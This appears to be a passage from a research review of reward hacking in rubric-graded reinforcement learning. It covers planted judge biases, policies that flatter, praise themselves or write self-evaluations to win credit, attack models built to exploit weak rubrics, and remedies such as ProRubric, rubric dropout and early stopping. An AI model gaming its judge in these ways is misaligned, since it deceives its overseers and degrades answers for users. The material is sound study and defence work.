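The stronger judge can also be wrong, and it may simply be stricter. A fixed amount of extra strictness would lower its whole curve, but it could not make that curve turn down while the other curve rises. Yang and colleagues concede that this argument fails if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy changes.

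### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training nobody can observe r_true, and a judge's many biases act together. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a test environment that adds one known bias to the reward:

reward = score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 · b

The bonus b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with one feature per run and eight runs in total. They measured quality by the ordinary judge's score, which has its own biases but does not include the bonus.

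Hacking appeared in six of them. The model did not adopt blessings on the instruction tasks or the layout on the medical tasks, possibly because it rarely wrote them there. In the six runs with hacking, Wang and colleagues dated its start to the first step at which two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the reward and the ordinary judge's score, and the share of high-scoring replies with the feature.

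| Task | Planted bias | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Start according to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

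The odds ratio measures how closely a feature goes with success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds that a successful reply has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 10% of successful replies and 20% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.1/0.9) / (0.2/0.8) = 0.44. Features with a ratio near 1 tended to take over early, and self-praise took over late. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on the task spreads features that accompany good replies and holds back those that accompany bad ones, but six runs are too few to establish this.

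Once hacking had begun, the feature usually spread quickly, except when it was layout. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A policy apparently exploits a bias fastest when it can already reliably produce what the judge favours.

Hacking reduced the models' ability. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, but the model that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. Its score on WritingBench, which is unrelated to the medical training, fell from 4.5 to 3.3, compared with 4.1 after training without the bias. Several hacked models showed no decline on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the planted preferences, in which case a developer who relied on it would miss the problem. All these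 tests measure the quality of replies, so they do not show whether a model that learns to exploit its judge also becomes more dishonest in other situations.

Wang and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model with data-analysis tools, to test whether a developer could catch hacking from ordinary training logs. The agent receives the prompts, replies, rewards and rubrics, but not the ordinary judge's separate score. It compares early replies with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs and estimates when it began. The agent found the hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in the layout run. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Every run contained hacking from a single planted bias, so the test did not measure the agent's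 false-alarm rate or its performance with several biases at once.

### Credit for criteria that a reply does not meet

The biases that policies find without such help are less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues cite reports of policies that learned to write longer replies, to flatter, or to praise themselves. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites models that wrote long evaluations of their own replies to persuade the judge that those replies met the criteria.

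In their own experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues planted nothing and looked for credit that the judge gave wrongly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. To approximate true quality, three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same replies against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit, and computed

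exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three models reject / weight of all new credits

This estimate is conservative because it requires a unanimous rejection. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority on the untrained model's replies.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
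| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend |

A judge with 83% agreement on the untrained model's replies may still be too unreliable for training, because training searches for replies on which the judge is wrong. By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the judge's new credit. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

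Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly given credits by the judge's mistake. The previous section's criterion, that a reply should recommend about 150 mEq of bicarbonate over four hours, illustrates the three kinds. In 36% of cases the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as stating the dose but not the period. In 35% it inferred something the reply did not say, such as a reduced dose when the reply only advised caution. In the remaining 29% it accepted content that was only related to the criterion, such as a general discussion of bicarbonate treatment. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

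### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a bad reply if the rubric is incomplete. In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reply that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital's name.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for such gaps by having a panel of three models compare replies from before and after training, with and without the rubric. They used the medical run with the stronger judge, where wrong credit was fairly rare. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

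The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things a reply should contain, and only 9% to correctness or things it should avoid. Listing what a good answer mentions is easier than listing every way an answer can be false or bloated. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training with a more balanced rubric.

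Rubrics written by a language model can also give credit for false claims. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) collects 169 tasks whose evidence does not support the kind of answer requested. One task is to give a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the supplied documents contain no prevention trials. A model given the task and documents wrote a rubric with full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials exist. Under this rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the documents give no such probability scored 36.

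Qin and colleagues tested each rubric in four steps:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
2. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes an answer that should score as high as possible.
3. A judge scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. A checking model decides whether the attacking answer makes claims that the evidence does not support. It uses a certificate, prepared for each task, that lists permitted and prohibited claims.

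The attack succeeds if the answer breaks the certificate and still scores at least as high as the honest answer. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubric. On 45 especially vulnerable tasks, it succeeded 36% to 98% of the time, but never against rubrics that followed the certificate. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the success rate on those tasks from 36% to 22% for the best rubric writer and from 67% to 49% for another.

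These percentages are rough. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics and attacking answers fixed and changed only the checking model, the success rate was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on the model. The percentages are also not predictions of what would happen in training, where the policy gets many more attempts than the attacker but, unlike the attacker, does not see the rubric.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues use a similar attack in RubricArmor to repair rubrics before training. One model writes a reply that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms the defect. A third revises the rubric so that the reply loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still there. The cycle runs up to seven times. After repair, rubrics gave the better of two replies the higher score 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1%. The figure was 71.7% when the attacker only described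 possible defects instead of writing a reply that had them. An actual reply evidently matters because the other models can check whether it gets full marks and whether it is bad.

Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with unrepaired rubrics, and 33.6% after training with repaired ones. This is indirect evidence that models hacked the repaired rubrics less. A direct test would track both the reward and an independent measure of quality during training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

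### How the criteria add up

Most rubric rewards are weighted sums, so a reply can offset a serious omission with easy points. For example, a rubric may give equal weight to the decision to send a patient to hospital and a reminder to drink water, even though the reminder is far easier to write.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the effect on Qwen3-4B after training with medical rubrics. On HealthBench's detailed rubrics for each prompt, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate physician-written criteria for whether the reply gets the main decision right for the user, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The replies became four times as long. In one, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. A language model graded the replies both times, so clinicians might find a larger or smaller loss.

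The researchers measured the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changes it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the reply meets every criterion in it:

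reward = Σₖ Wₖ · Πᵢ qᵢ / Σₖ Wₖ

Wₖ is the total weight of group k, and the product runs over the criteria in that group, with qᵢ = 1 if the reply meets criterion i and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric has four criteria, each with weight 0.25, in two groups of two. One group contains the hospital decision and the reminder to drink, and the policy gets the decision right 10% of the time. Under a plain sum, including the reminder always adds 0.25 to the reward. With groups, it adds 0.5 when the decision is also right and nothing otherwise, which is 0.05 on average. If the policy nearly always includes the reminder, getting the decision right adds almost 0.5 on average, compared with 0.25 under the plain sum.

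Each group's description also ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for the whole group. The table compares this method with simpler changes.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Detailed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
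| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Gunjal and colleagues had already found that the overall rating works better than separate verdicts. It did as well as ProRubric here, so the grouping seems unnecessary in medicine. In science, where the criteria require specific derivations, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and the simpler versions at most 3.2. Shorter replies hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the loss. The training prompts do not explain it either, since SFT on example answers from the same collection raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 66.3.

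All the reinforcement learning runs in the table still ended far below the untrained model on those criteria. ProRubric adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can still earn credit. The model trained with it wrote replies about three times as long as the untrained model's.

### How much other remedies help

Mahmoud and colleagues greatly reduced wrong credit by replacing GPT-4o-mini with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The loss of overall quality, which the panel judged without a rubric, also fell from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but the panel still preferred the untrained models.

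Several judges should be harder to exploit than one, unless they share biases. The model graders of the 2026 olympiad proofs may have shared some, since they were too generous on the same two problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites 2024 work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which combining several reward models reduced hacking but did not end it. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for evaluation, so their results do not show how well it would work as a training reward.

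A developer also has to decide whether the judge sees the policy's chain of thought. If the judge scores the chain as well as the answer, training pushes the policy to write reasoning that scores well, and people lose a chance to notice reward hacking there. Hiding the chain from the judge removes this direct pressure, but some indirect pressure remains because training still reinforces whatever reasoning comes before a high-scoring answer.

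**Changing the criteria during training.** Yang, Guo and colleagues try to make shortcuts unreliable. At every step, their program leaves out a random share f of each rubric's criteria, and it uses the same subset for all replies to a prompt so that the rewards stay comparable. On average, this rubric dropout only multiplies the advantages by 1 − f, and dividing by the standard deviation removes such a factor. It also adds noise, with variance

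f(1 − f) · Σₖ wₖ² δₖ²

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and δₖ is the difference between this reply's verdict and the group's average. With an advantage of 1 and f = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 if the advantage comes from a single criterion, and 0.16 if it comes from ten criteria that contribute 0.1 each. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a much less steady reward than a broad improvement. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect, because two copies are dropped together only a quarter of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria as a block did even better.

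The table gives the stronger judge's score for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

| Training | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Dropout of about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Dropout of about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, and at 60% it no longer helped in medicine. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the replies did worse than no change, at 27.0% in medicine. *MetaRubric* (2026) proposes using the policy's errors to guide revisions of the rubric during training.

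**Early stopping.** The same table also supports ending training sooner. The science model with the full rubric reached 67.5% at its best checkpoint, about ten points above the score dropout maintained later in training. This comparison slightly favors early stopping because it picks the best checkpoint after the fact. But a developer could come close to that result by having a stronger judge periodically grade a small test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is too expensive for grading every training reply but not for occasional checks.

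Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and let it write replies. They then compared the average log-probability per token of these replies without the rubric in the prompt, ℓ_without, and with it, ℓ_with:

Δ = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

If the replies average −0.9 per token without the rubric and −0.6 with it, Δ is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, Δ moves towards zero. In all four runs, Δ had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The weak judge's own score was still at or near its highest when training ended, so it gave no sign that training should stop. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, and the signal needs testing on other tasks.

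**KL limits.** In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 prevented the hacking and restored the score on the physicians' criteria, but it did so by blocking most of the learning, so the gain on the detailed rubrics largely disappeared.

**Human audits.** In these studies, people mainly checked the measurement tools. Qin and colleagues report that human labels matched the automatic verdicts in 38 of 40 cases. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with medical and science experts about as much as human graders agree with one another. Neither comparison shows how much hacking regular human grading would prevent during training, or how many replies people would have to read.
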